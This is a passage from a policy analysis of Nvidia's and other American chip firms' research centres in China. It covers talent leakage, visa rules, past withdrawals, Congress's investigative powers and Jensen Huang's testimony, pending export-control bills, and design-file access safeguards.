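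Reason's *Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks Attack Nvidia for Expanding Its Chinese Facility* applies a similar argument to the Shanghai centre, warning that pulling out of the Chinese AI market would push China towards self-sufficiency and harm the American economy and national security. But the senators were asking about a research centre, and a firm can sell chips in a country without designing them there. In November 2026 Nvidia was in the opposite position, with thousands of staff in China but no sales of its licensed AI chips. Programmers who can't buy the chips have little reason to stay with CUDA, even if Nvidia employs many engineers in their country.

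Programmers' habit of using CUDA can also help Nvidia's competitors. Moore Threads' platform readily accepts CUDA code, so some of the software Nvidia encourages Chinese programmers to write may end up running on Chinese chips.

CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an analysis of the controls up to late 2023, warns that American chip firms use revenue from China to pay for research, so losing that market could eventually weaken them. It also describes a long-standing Chinese effort to persuade domestic buyers to stop using American chips. Closing the research centres might speed up that effort.

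China could also retaliate. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, and that August Intel abandoned a $5.4 billion acquisition after Chinese regulators failed to approve it. A firm with other business in China would risk similar treatment if it closed its research centre, although neither of these cases was a response to such a closure.

### Where chip and AI engineers train and work

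MacroPolo, then the research arm of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. About 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. 42% worked in the United States and 28% worked in China, up from 11% in 2019. Huang often says that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, which is close to the share who trained in China but well above the share who work there.

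Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2020 that about 40% of highly skilled workers in the American chip industry were born abroad, most often in India or China. A Chinese industry white paper put China's chip workforce at about 541,000 that year, with roughly 200,000 in design. It also forecast a large shortage of workers, so an engineer leaving an American firm in Shanghai would have had plenty of job offers.

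The usual figure for the American shortage comes from a 2023 forecast by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Oxford Economics that 67,000 new chip jobs could go unfilled by 2030, including about 27,300 for engineers and 13,400 for computer scientists. The association represents employers who want more visas and training money, and the forecast predates the AI coding agents that one of Nvidia's Chinese engineers expects to take over test work. Moving all 2,000 of Nvidia's Shanghai jobs to the United States would be a serious problem for the company, but if the forecast is right, it would add only about 5% to the national shortage of engineers and computer scientists.

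American universities could supply some replacements, although many of their graduates are foreign too. Temporary visa holders earn 42% of American master's degrees and 38% of doctorates in science and engineering, according to *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026), a briefing from the immigration advocacy group Forum Together. It cites the National Science Foundation's finding that about three-quarters of the visa holders who earn doctorates are still in the country five years later.

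Friendly countries can also supply engineers. India's government says the country has about a fifth of the world's chip designers. The government is promoting its own industry, but many chip firms already have large design offices in India, which suggests that it does have many engineers. This weakens the argument that firms should stay in China because engineers are scarce. The shortage is a stronger argument against closing the centres while also making it harder to hire foreigners in the United States.

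### What firms did when visas ran short

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign graduates for three years, renewable once. If firms that can't get these visas hire the same kind of people abroad, limiting one route to talent mostly moves the work. The best evidence on whether this happens is *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2019). Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, combined visa records with confidential government surveys of 2,263 American multinationals.

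Glennon's first test used the 2004 cut in the annual limit on new H-1B visas for private companies, from 195,000 to 65,000. Demand has exceeded the limit ever since. She measured how much each company had depended on the visas in 2001, when anyone who qualified could get one, by dividing its applications by its number of American employees. She then compared how employment at the companies' foreign offices changed after 2004.

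Companies that depended heavily on visas increased their foreign employment by 27% more than companies that had not applied for any. The two groups had followed similar paths before 2004, which makes it less likely that the dependent companies were already growing faster. In another version of the test, each extra percentage point of dependence went with 3–8% more growth abroad, or 35–90 people at an average foreign operation, which employed 1,151. Research employment abroad also rose.

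The second test used the visa lottery that the government held in 2007 and 2008 because so many employers applied in the first days. Some companies lost more visas than others by chance, and those companies hired more people abroad and were more likely to open offices in new countries. According to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary of the study, losing visas equal to 1% of a company's initial workforce raised the growth rate of its foreign offices by 12–16%.

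In the later version of the study, published in *Management Science* in 2024, Glennon estimates that the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for each visa refused, and that the most international companies hired 0.9. Most of the growth was in China, India and Canada.

Large chip designers have offices in many countries, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to what they would do without visas. But Glennon studied multinationals of all kinds, and her data end in 2014, long before the outbound investment rules. Firms that lost visas now would probably send more of their AI chip design to India or Canada.

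She also studied the loss of visas, which stops firms from bringing foreign staff to the United States, whereas a ban on research centres would stop them from employing staff in a rival country. The same reasoning suggests that a firm forced out of Shanghai would try to bring some staff to the United States and expand its offices elsewhere. That doesn't mean it would replace 90% of the jobs, because closing an office breaks up teams that already work together, while a firm denied a visa usually loses only someone it hoped to hire.

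### What the newer visa rules would do

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. A federal judge struck down the government's implementation of the fee in June 2026, and an appeals court refused in July to pause that decision, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Trump still extended the order for another year in September, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

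Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) estimates that the $100,000 H-1B fee applied to 71% of registrations for Indian citizens but only 16% of those for Chinese citizens, most of whom were already in the United States, often as students. An engineer at a Shanghai research centre would be among the 16%. The fee would therefore have made it expensive to move a closing centre's staff on H-1B visas, while barely affecting Chinese graduates of American universities.

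A newer proposal would affect both groups. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge employers $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit, wherever the worker is. That is about $17,200 a year over the full six years of a visa. Nvidia could easily pay that for an experienced chip designer, but a start-up might not pay it for a new graduate. Glennon told Fortune that employers would stop sponsoring entry-level workers, according to *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

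Economists disagree about how much hiring such a fee would drive abroad. Borjas (2026) calculates in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* that H-1B workers earn 16% less on average than comparable Americans, so employers may be willing to pay a lot for a visa. In his simulations, the fee that raises the most revenue is between $118,000 and $264,000 and has little or no effect on the number of workers hired. Demand stays strong even when he lets firms move some jobs abroad.

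The early figures fit both views. American consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than a year earlier, but Forum Together notes that employers still used up the year's quota. The fee seems to have changed who gets a visa more than how many people get one. A company can still lose the engineers it wants, and Reuters reports that Alphabet, which owns Google, is expanding in India as visas become harder to use.

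Chip firms can also move existing staff on the L-1 visa, which has no annual limit and is for people who have worked for the same company abroad for at least a year. Neither H-1B fee applies to it. But it lasts only five to seven years, and engineers born in China often wait several years for permanent residence. If they need an H-1B to stay longer, the proposed fee would apply even though they were already in the country.

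### Micron's Shanghai design team

Micron's withdrawal is the best-documented case of a chip firm giving up design work in China. In January 2022 the company confirmed that by the end of the year it would close its Shanghai team of about 150 engineers, which designed DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Micron kept its other work in the city, including work on flash storage products.

Micron said it wanted the Shanghai site to concentrate on flash. A current employee instead attributed the closure to a loss of technical know-how when Chinese firms poached staff and managers, according to *Chip maker Micron to close DRAM design operations in Shanghai* (South China Morning Post, 2022). Micron denied this. But *Micron to Shut Down DRAM Chip Design Team in Shanghai* (Caixin, 2022) cited several people in the industry who gave a similar explanation, and reported that domestic competitors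 had already hired many of the engineers. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has less reason to keep investing in a team that its competitors keep recruiting from.

Micron offered to help about 40 core members move to the United States with their families, according to Oliver's *Micron Technology disbands its DRAM design team in Shanghai*. Other reports mention India as a second destination. SemiMedia's *Micron to disband Shanghai DRAM design team* (2022) said it was unclear how many would accept. Zheng Hua, a former senior director of the Shanghai centre, moved to Atlanta to lead Micron's site there. There is no public count of where the rest went.

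Even so, the closure seems to have come late. Chen Rang, an investor in the Chinese chip industry, told the South China Morning Post that the Shanghai team had already lost more than a third of its 300 members. If all 40 core engineers had moved abroad and a third of the other 110 had joined Chinese competitors, those competitors would have gained about 37 people from the closure. They may already have gained more than that through poaching, though some of the earlier leavers probably went elsewhere.

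Many American memory designers had never put their design teams in China, according to Wang Lifu, an analyst quoted in the same article. That is reasonable evidence that a memory company can do without a Chinese design centre. It is weaker evidence about Nvidia, whose business depends more on software and on working closely with AI developers.

### Marvell, IBM and later withdrawals

Marvell, an American designer of networking and storage chips, cut its research staff in China in October 2022 and again in March 2023. The second round was part of about 320 job cuts worldwide, or 4% of Marvell's workforce. Chinese media reported that the company was ending research in the country. Two months later, Marvell announced it would expand its design centre in Vietnam.

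IBM closed its main research and development operations in China in August 2024, affecting more than 1,000 jobs, and moved the work to other countries, including India. Its Chinese revenue had fallen by almost a fifth in 2023. IBM told customers in China that the change would not affect its support for them. A firm would probably act this way if it valued the engineers mainly for their low cost and its local market was shrinking. The case also suggests that a firm can keep its customers after closing its laboratories.

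Other American technology companies have cut back in China. In 2024 Microsoft asked several hundred cloud computing and AI staff there to consider moving abroad, though it did not close its offices. Amazon shut an AI laboratory in Shanghai in July 2025, and one of its scientists blamed tensions between the United States and China. The following month Micron stopped developing flash memory for phones and cut more jobs in China, reportedly several hundred. It had earlier promised to concentrate on flash in Shanghai, but it ended some of that work.

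These companies chose when to leave, which probably reduced their losses. They could finish projects, move the people they most wanted to keep and wait until the local business mattered less. A government order with a short deadline would leave less time for this. None of the companies has published how many of its dismissed staff joined Chinese competitors, so the withdrawals are better evidence of what firms can manage without than of what China gained.

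Moving an engineer abroad does not end the risk either. China's Qiming programme offers signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 to experts it recruits from abroad in fields including chips, according to CSIS. An engineer who moves from Shanghai to California may be a more attractive recruit after a few years there.

### One closure against ten years of departures

Suppose a centre has 1,000 engineers, 10% leave each year, and a third of those join local competitors. Competitors then gain about 33 engineers a year. If the company closes the centre and a third of the staff join competitors, about 333 move at once, as many as in ten years of normal departures, and no more follow from the centre after that.

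Different assumptions change the result considerably:

| What happens to the centre | Engineers joining competitors in year 1 | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays open and fills every vacancy | 33 | 333 |
| Stays open, but duller work raises departures to 15% a year | 50 | 500 |
| Stops hiring and shrinks by 10% a year | 33 | 217 |
| Closes; a third join competitors | 333 | 333 |
| Closes; 27% move abroad and a third of the rest join competitors | 244 | 244 |
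| Closes; nobody moves abroad and half join competitors | 500 | 500 |

The 27% comes from Micron, which offered relocation to 40 of its 150 engineers, and generously assumes that all 40 accepted. The other percentages are invented, but they show that relocation matters a lot and that a hiring freeze sends fewer people to competitors than either closing the site or keeping it at full size. Under a freeze, however, the remaining engineers keep learning about new chips, and may leave faster if they think the site has no future.

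Counting people treats old and new knowledge as equally useful. Suppose instead that half of what engineers know about a firm's designs goes out of date every two years. If the centre has been open for a long time, the know-how its former staff have brought to competitors then settles at a level equivalent to about 96 fully up-to-date engineers:

33.3 / (ln 2 / 2) ≈ 96

Closing the centre adds 333 more, for a total of about 429, which halves every two years because no new leavers arrive. It drops below 96 after a little more than four years. If the knowledge ages this quickly, closure helps the competitors for about four years and hurts them after that. If it never ages, as with a good general sense of how to test a chip, closure helps them for ten years before it starts to hurt them. A government that thinks the next few years will decide the competition in AI therefore has more reason to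 worry about the initial release, while one planning for the 2030s has more reason to worry about the continuing supply.

The calculation also leaves out the new recruits. A centre that fills 100 vacancies a year trains 100 more engineers, mostly local ones, in methods they could not easily learn at a Chinese university. This is the strongest reason for closing it. MetaX's founders spent years at AMD's Shanghai centre before they became AMD's competitors. But Huawei or Moore Threads might otherwise have hired those recruits straight from university, and while they work for an American firm, they are improving American products.

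A Chinese chip designer would gain much less from 333 laid-off workers who ran tests supplied by headquarters than from 30 who had taken an AI chip through layout together. A closure is especially likely to put whole teams on the job market, because colleagues lose their jobs on the same day and a competitor can hire them as a group. Chinese chip firms can afford large teams, but they may not need several hundred engineers with the same skills at once.

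Chip firms know, or could find out, most of the facts needed to settle this question: how many engineers leave each year, where they go, which designs they worked on and how many would accept a move abroad.

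## What can Congress find out, and what can it compel?

American chip firms know how many engineers leave their Chinese offices and which designs those engineers could open. Any member of Congress can ask for this information, but only a committee or a vote of a full chamber can force firms to hand it over, and in practice that requires support from the majority party.

| Tool | Who can use it | What the firm must do | What follows a refusal |
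|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing | Bad publicity |
| Committee request for documents | Usually the committee's chair | Nothing, but lying to a committee investigation is a crime | Perhaps a subpoena |
| Licensing data | Chair or senior minority member of a committee responsible for export controls | Nothing, because the request goes to BIS | The firm has no say; the committee can subpoena BIS |
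| Review by the Government Accountability Office | Mainly committees | Usually nothing | The office reports without the firm's help |
| Hearing | A committee | Tell the truth if it attends | Perhaps a subpoena |
| Subpoena | A committee, or its chair if the rules allow | Produce records or testify | Prosecution for contempt, or a lawsuit |
| Legislation | Both chambers and, usually, the president | Obey | Whatever penalties the law sets |

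### The Banks–Warren letter

On 28 May 2025, twelve days after the Financial Times reported Nvidia's plans for a research centre in Shanghai, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Jensen Huang with three arguments against it. The Senate Banking Committee published the letter.

They first argued that Nvidia's most valuable property is knowledge and digital designs, so staff could leak design information, or others could steal it, "without physical evidence and without a license". This describes the enforcement gap well.

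Next, they objected to the reported plan to study what Chinese customers wanted and what Washington's rules required. They said the plan risked violating "the spirit, if not the written word" of the export controls, conceding that it might be legal.

The senators' last argument was that the centre would train people who later strengthened China's own industry. They quoted an Nvidia advertisement for engineers in Shanghai to "guide the development of next-generation deep learning hardware and software". This is the best supported of their three arguments, but Biren was the wrong example to use. MetaX, whose founders came from AMD's Shanghai centre, would have been a better one. The argument also concerns the legal gap.

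The senators then asked Nvidia to explain, by 20 June:

- what research and engineering the site would do, and how this would differ from Nvidia's existing work in China;
- which types of chip it would work on, how their performance compared with the export thresholds, and whether Nvidia meant to raise AI performance while staying below them;
- how much the site would cost, and what share of Nvidia's worldwide research spending it would receive;
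- how many engineers would work there, and what percentage of the technical jobs would go to Chinese nationals;
- why Nvidia would not do the work in the United States or an allied country;
- how it would prevent the theft or transfer of chip designs and CUDA, and the poaching of staff;
- how it would respond if Chinese officials demanded technology, formally or informally, with details of any past demands;
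- what subsidies, tax benefits or other support it received or expected from Chinese governments.

It is not clear whether Nvidia ever answered. The company had no legal duty to, and two senators writing on their own could not impose one. Even a false answer might have gone unpunished, because the federal law on false statements to Congress covers committee investigations but generally not correspondence with individual members.

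Most of the letter's questions were also easy to avoid. They concerned a planned facility, and about a week earlier Nvidia had told China Daily that it was only renting space for existing employees. The company could have replied that there was no new facility and left those questions blank. The questions about its current work, past demands from officials and existing subsidies would have been harder to avoid.

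The senators did not ask for some of the most important facts: how many engineers had already left for Chinese competitors, whether the Shanghai team could access source code or netlists, and which export licences covered its work.

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren did get publicity. Banks' office said in a press release, *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility* (2025), that the two had urged Nvidia to halt activities that could empower the Chinese Communist Party, but their letter asked only for information and "more transparency".

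### What internal records added

The House Select Committee on China got much further with DeepSeek because it obtained Nvidia's own records. The company's lawyers can answer a letter truthfully without disclosing much that is useful, but engineers discussing a customer's software write without Congress in mind and record what they did and when. The records showed that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek, which the company had not volunteered.

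Nvidia also had more reason to cooperate, because the select committee could follow a request with a subpoena. In April 2025, the committee subpoenaed three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies.

But the committee did little with what it learned about know-how. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, ended his letter to the commerce secretary with two recommendations (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He wanted clearer limits on H200 exports, to stop prohibited users from gaining the kind of access the Chinese military had gained through DeepSeek, and tighter restrictions on Chinese AI models in the United States. Neither would stop an American chip firm's engineers from giving a Chinese AI company the same advice again.

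A committee could ask for similar records about research centres. The most useful would be lists of which teams in China can open which design files, logs of what they opened, and personnel notes on where departing engineers went. Most large companies have the lists and logs. The personnel notes are less reliable, since people who leave for a competitor do not always say so.

### What BIS must tell Congress

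Committees can also get information about a firm from the government. BIS keeps licence applications secret from the public, but the Export Control Reform Act does not let it withhold them from Congress. The bureau must give them to a committee responsible for export controls if the chair or most senior minority member asks. The main committees are Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. Committee members may not publish what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

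Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, so she could ask BIS, without Republican votes or Nvidia's cooperation, whether the company held licences to share chip technology with its Shanghai engineers. The answer would have helped explain how those engineers can lawfully do physical design for data-centre GPUs. If BIS had issued no such licence, the committee could have asked Nvidia why it thought it did not need one.

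In August 2025, President Trump signed the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act. The Commerce Department must now report to Congress each year on applications to export controlled items to certain organisations in China and other arms-embargoed countries. For each application, it must name the applicant and the recipient, describe the item, estimate its value and give the decision. It must also report on its checks of how recipients used the items.

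The act will reveal little about research centres, because it covers only recipients on the Entity List or on a separate list of military users. It would show an application to send technology to Moore Threads, but not a licence for Nvidia to send the same technology to its own Shanghai subsidiary, which is on neither list. Members of Congress who want that information still have to ask for it.

A more basic weakness of licensing data is that it covers only what companies thought they needed a licence for. BIS would have nothing to pass on to Congress about a file that a firm had misclassified or a design that an engineer had explained to a new employer.

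### Reviews by the Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It gives priority to requests from committee leaders of either party, and the export control law guarantees it access to BIS's licensing records. It has no general power to demand a private company's files, so it can find out more about how well BIS does its job than about what happens inside Nvidia.

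In 2002, the GAO examined how the Commerce Department controlled the release of technology to foreign nationals working in the United States. Commerce officials had searched visa applications for possible unlicensed releases and sent 160 cases to field offices, but the department could not readily say what had happened to them. It had attached security conditions to almost all its licences, but its staff did not regularly visit companies to check that they were complying.

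That review is too old to show how well BIS performs now. But a new one could show how many licences BIS has issued for technology at American-owned sites in China, what conditions it imposed and how often anyone checked that they were met. No one outside the government has this information. Such a review often takes a year or more, and the GAO can only recommend changes.

### Huang's testimony

In June 2026, Warren invited Huang to a public hearing on artificial intelligence. In her letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she offered him five minutes to speak before taking questions, and a chance to give Nvidia's views on export controls and its business in China. Huang declined and instead offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*.

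Warren complained that Nvidia's CEO had still found time to dine privately with Republican senators (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*). She could do little else, because a subpoena needed Republican support.

Huang lost that protection in November, when the smuggling scandal turned senior Republicans against him. On 1 December 2026 the leaders of the select committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned him under oath in private for nearly 12 hours. They released a 253-page transcript three days later. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

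The head of a company with 42,000 employees cannot remember everything, and when a witness claims to have forgotten something, prosecutors can rarely prove otherwise. Sworn testimony is therefore less useful without documents to compare it with. A committee that wanted to know what engineers in Shanghai can see would also learn more by questioning the managers who grant them access.

One of Huang's answers was directly relevant to the research centres. He said he had no knowledge of China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, or of the laws that can oblige Chinese citizens to help it. Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, highlighted this in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). They accuse Huang of "willful blindness" and chose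 their excerpts to support that accusation.

Even so, Huang's answer is surprising, given that Nvidia employs more than 4,000 people in China. Eighteen months earlier, Banks and Warren had asked him in writing what the company would do if Chinese officials demanded its technology. Others at Nvidia may have prepared for such a demand, but nothing in Huang's testimony suggests that he had.

Two days later, Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee for about three hours. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, opened by raising chip smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access to chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang acknowledged in public for the first time that smugglers were taking Nvidia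 chips into China.

Senators also asked about Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US officials allege that she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and investigators are examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang admitted a personal relationship with Alice Huang, but said in his written statement that he "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her" and had not believed she was a spy (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

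Research staff in China received much less attention. Huang's written statement does not mention them, though he promised stronger physical and computer security, a chief compliance officer and a new board committee on national security. None of the six topics the House chairmen highlighted from their interview concerns the engineers' work. Someone may have raised it during the roughly 15 hours of the two sessions, but the committees publicised mostly material about smuggling and Huang's judgement.

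Smuggling is an easier subject for a hearing because investigators can count equipment. According to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, an unofficial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026), Huang told Senator Chris Van Hollen that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the equipment there with what it had shipped, and found no evidence to support the claims. He then admitted that Nvidia was still learning about companies affiliated with Megaspeed from news reports. So even a stock check can miss equipment if the company does not know where to look. Nvidia could not run even this kind of check on the knowledge of engineers who have left.

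Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified the day before that he had been given direct access to shape Commerce Department export rules before they came out, and that he had shared draft directives with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. This is Kim's account of the testimony, as reported in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026).

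A draft export rule can be valuable even though it contains no chip designs, because a customer who learns of a new threshold early can order chips before it takes effect. If Kim's account is right, the information came from Nvidia's legal department, and closing the Shanghai office would not have protected it.

Scott also said he would demand that Nvidia keep all records relating to the committee's inquiry, "no matter how tangential you may deem them to be". Destroying records to keep them out of a congressional proceeding is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and a formal demand makes it harder to claim that a deletion was innocent. The demand does not itself give the committee any documents.

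Such a demand could matter a great deal for research centres, because companies routinely delete old computer logs, including those that show who opened a design file before resigning. But Scott's inquiry is about restricted chips reaching China, so Nvidia could reasonably argue that the inquiry does not cover its Shanghai engineers' access records. A committee that wants those records would need to name them in its demand.

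### Subpoenas and refusals

At the same hearing, the Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes BIS. Lutnick had agreed to testify on 17 December after rescheduling an earlier appearance. Thom Tillis, a Republican, proposed the subpoena to make sure he appeared, and the committee approved it by voice vote with no audible opposition. If Lutnick does not appear, Scott can issue it without asking the committee again.

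Lotz and Pantazi expect senators to ask Lutnick about reports that he delayed action against suspected smugglers. The senators could also ask how many licences BIS has granted for sharing chip technology with American firms' staff in China. Lutnick's department has that figure, and he could give it without naming a company.

Scott and Warren said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's whole board as well. The directors could say what they knew about Huang's conduct, but they probably couldn't say which files a verification team can open.

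If a witness defies a subpoena, the committee has two main ways to respond:

- **Criminal contempt.** The full House or Senate votes to refer the witness to the Justice Department. A conviction carries between one month and a year in prison. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, both former advisers to Trump, each served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. The department can also decline to prosecute.
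- **A civil lawsuit.** The chamber asks a court to order the witness to comply. Someone who disobeys the order is then in contempt of court as well.

The Senate used the second method against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website that senators were investigating over sex trafficking. A subcommittee subpoenaed the company's records in October 2015. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered the executive to comply that August. The subcommittee got the documents and published its findings in January 2017. A determined company can therefore delay an investigation for more than a year, and by then a chip firm may be selling its next generation of processors.

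Nvidia would have few good grounds for refusing a committee's demand for information. Companies have no Fifth Amendment right to silence, and a committee can insist on seeing trade secrets, though it would be sensible to read them in private. The committee must have a legislative purpose, and considering new export controls clearly is one.

A cabinet secretary is harder to compel than a company. If the president claims executive privilege, the Justice Department will not normally prosecute an official who defies a subpoena on that basis. The law that lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas does not cover executive officials who refuse in their official capacity. The subpoena for Lutnick therefore puts political pressure on him but would be difficult to enforce in court.

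Congress has the least power over people and records in China. It can order Nvidia, which is based in California, to produce records the company controls, but it has no practical way to make a Chinese engineer in Shanghai testify. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is uncertain whether a congressional committee counts as such a body, and a company might use that uncertainty to delay.

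The questions that Banks and Warren asked differ a lot in how easily a subpoena could answer them:

| Question | Where the answer is | Chance of getting it by subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| What the Shanghai staff work on | Project and personnel records | Good |
| Which chips, and how powerful | Design records in California | Good |
| How many are Chinese nationals | Personnel records, partly in China | Fairly good |
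| What protects the designs | Security policies and access logs | Good, if the logs still exist |
| What Chinese governments pay or offer | The subsidiary's accounts and contracts | Fairly good |
| What Chinese officials have demanded | Managers in China, and any reports they made | Poor for intelligence requests, which Chinese law keeps secret |

The power to issue subpoenas also depends on which party controls Congress. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned Huang that a "big change in leadership" was coming in a couple of months, with "a lot more subpoena power", according to Decoding Fox News. Warren could only invite Huang in June 2026, but may find it easier to compel him once a new Congress meets in January 2027.

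### Do the pending bills reach know-how?

Congress can also change the rules, which is its only way to close a legal gap. Moolenaar and Mast want it to pass export control legislation before the end of 2026. Members have introduced several bills, but any that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

| Bill | What it would mainly do | Does it reach know-how? | Progress |
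|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going to China | No | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location | No | Introduced in both chambers in May 2025 |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines | Only through limits on servicing | Introduced in 2026 |
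| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control the use of restricted items over a network | Very little | House passed it in January 2026 |
| Senator Hawley's bill | Ban Americans from doing AI research in China | Yes | Introduced in January 2025 |

Mast's AI Overwatch Act follows the procedure for foreign arms sales. The government would have to notify Congress before licensing the export of advanced chips to China and certain other countries, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the export. Members would learn much more about who is buying chips, but nothing new about design files that a firm sends to its own staff.

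The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. It would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are, and to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with them. These location checks could not track what engineers know. Nvidia says it has already developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, though Huang told senators that not every customer or country would accept it.

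Although its full title refers to hardware, the MATCH Act comes slightly closer to controlling know-how, because it would restrict the servicing of chipmaking machines at certain Chinese factories as well as sales. These machines need constant maintenance by specialists, so the factories would lose the specialists' skill and spare parts. This would affect companies such as ASML, but not a centre that designs processors.

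The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over renting out computing power, which BIS has begun to restrict under its existing powers. The "items" the bill covers include technology, so it could in theory also apply when someone in Shanghai opens a controlled design on an American server. BIS can already treat that as an export, so the bill would add little there.

Only one of these bills directly restricts research. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed American investors. The bill would bar Americans and American companies from AI research and development in China or with certain Chinese organisations. It would also ban trade with China in AI technology and intellectual property.

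The ban would clearly affect some of Nvidia's work in Shanghai. The teams working on robots, self-driving cars and software for running AI models are doing AI research by any ordinary definition. Chip verification and layout are less clearly AI research, because a processor that runs AI is not itself an AI system. Much would also depend on whether the ban covered a subsidiary registered in China or only its American parent. If it covered only the parent, lawyers would argue about how closely headquarters could direct the work.

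The bill is also very broad. Critics pointed out that its ban on importing Chinese AI could make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The bill treats an engineer who helps design an unreleased GPU the same as one who improves a public software library. It would force firms to close or greatly reduce their AI teams in China, which would put many experienced engineers on the job market at once.

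Even Hawley's bill would not stop a Chinese engineer from leaving an American firm and using ordinary professional skill at a Chinese one. It could only prevent the American firm from training more such engineers in China.

Chip companies also influence which bills pass. Warren accused Huang of lobbying in December 2025 to block the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip firms offer advanced chips to American customers before Chinese ones. Congress left the bill out of that month's defence act. A rule on research centres would probably meet at least as much resistance, since it would affect how the firms develop their products as well as where they sell them.

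## Which safeguards could narrow the gap?

Firms and governments cannot stop engineers from using their general skills at a new employer, but they can limit what engineers in China learn about a particular American chip and make it riskier to copy its files. The options differ in which kinds of leak they block, how much they cost, how anyone could check compliance, and how firms could get around them.

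### Limiting what engineers can open

The simplest safeguard is to let engineers open only the files they need for their task. BIS has long required this when it licenses firms to share controlled chip technology with foreign staff in the United States. An older set of conditions in BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals* limited each person to the minimum needed for the job. Chip designers could learn only enough about manufacturing to make their layouts work in the factory.

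Giving each layout team in Shanghai only a few blocks of a GPU would limit what engineers could leak from memory as well as through copied files, though it would also make the teams less useful, as Nvidia's "test executor" described. But managers may grant exceptions when a launch is late, and colleagues can pool what they know over lunch. According to its *Deemed Export FAQs*, BIS reviews individual employees because there is "no more effective way" to disclose design know-how than working side by side.

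A firm can also keep design files on servers outside China and have its Shanghai engineers work on them remotely. The firm still needs a licence to show them controlled technology, and the distance slows their work. But this setup makes bulk copying harder and keeps the access records where American investigators can get them. The main weakness is that engineers can still photograph their screens.

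### How a leak got past TSMC

TSMC has more reason than almost any other company to guard its manufacturing secrets, but its controls still failed to prevent copying. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines, then obtained secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process through former colleagues. Chen photographed and copied the material, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV, an American radio station.

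The news site Parameter reports that TSMC's monitoring systems detected suspicious access in July 2025. Prosecutors dated Chen's first requests to the second half of 2023, so the leak may have lasted well over a year. Like the printing records at SK Hynix's Shanghai office, TSMC's monitoring helped to catch the people involved but did not prevent the leak.

Access logs work better if someone reviews them regularly and investigates when engineers open files unrelated to their work. An auditor can check this by comparing a sample of logs with the list of who may open which files. A careless firm could undermine the system by letting staff share accounts or deleting logs early.

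### When engineers resign

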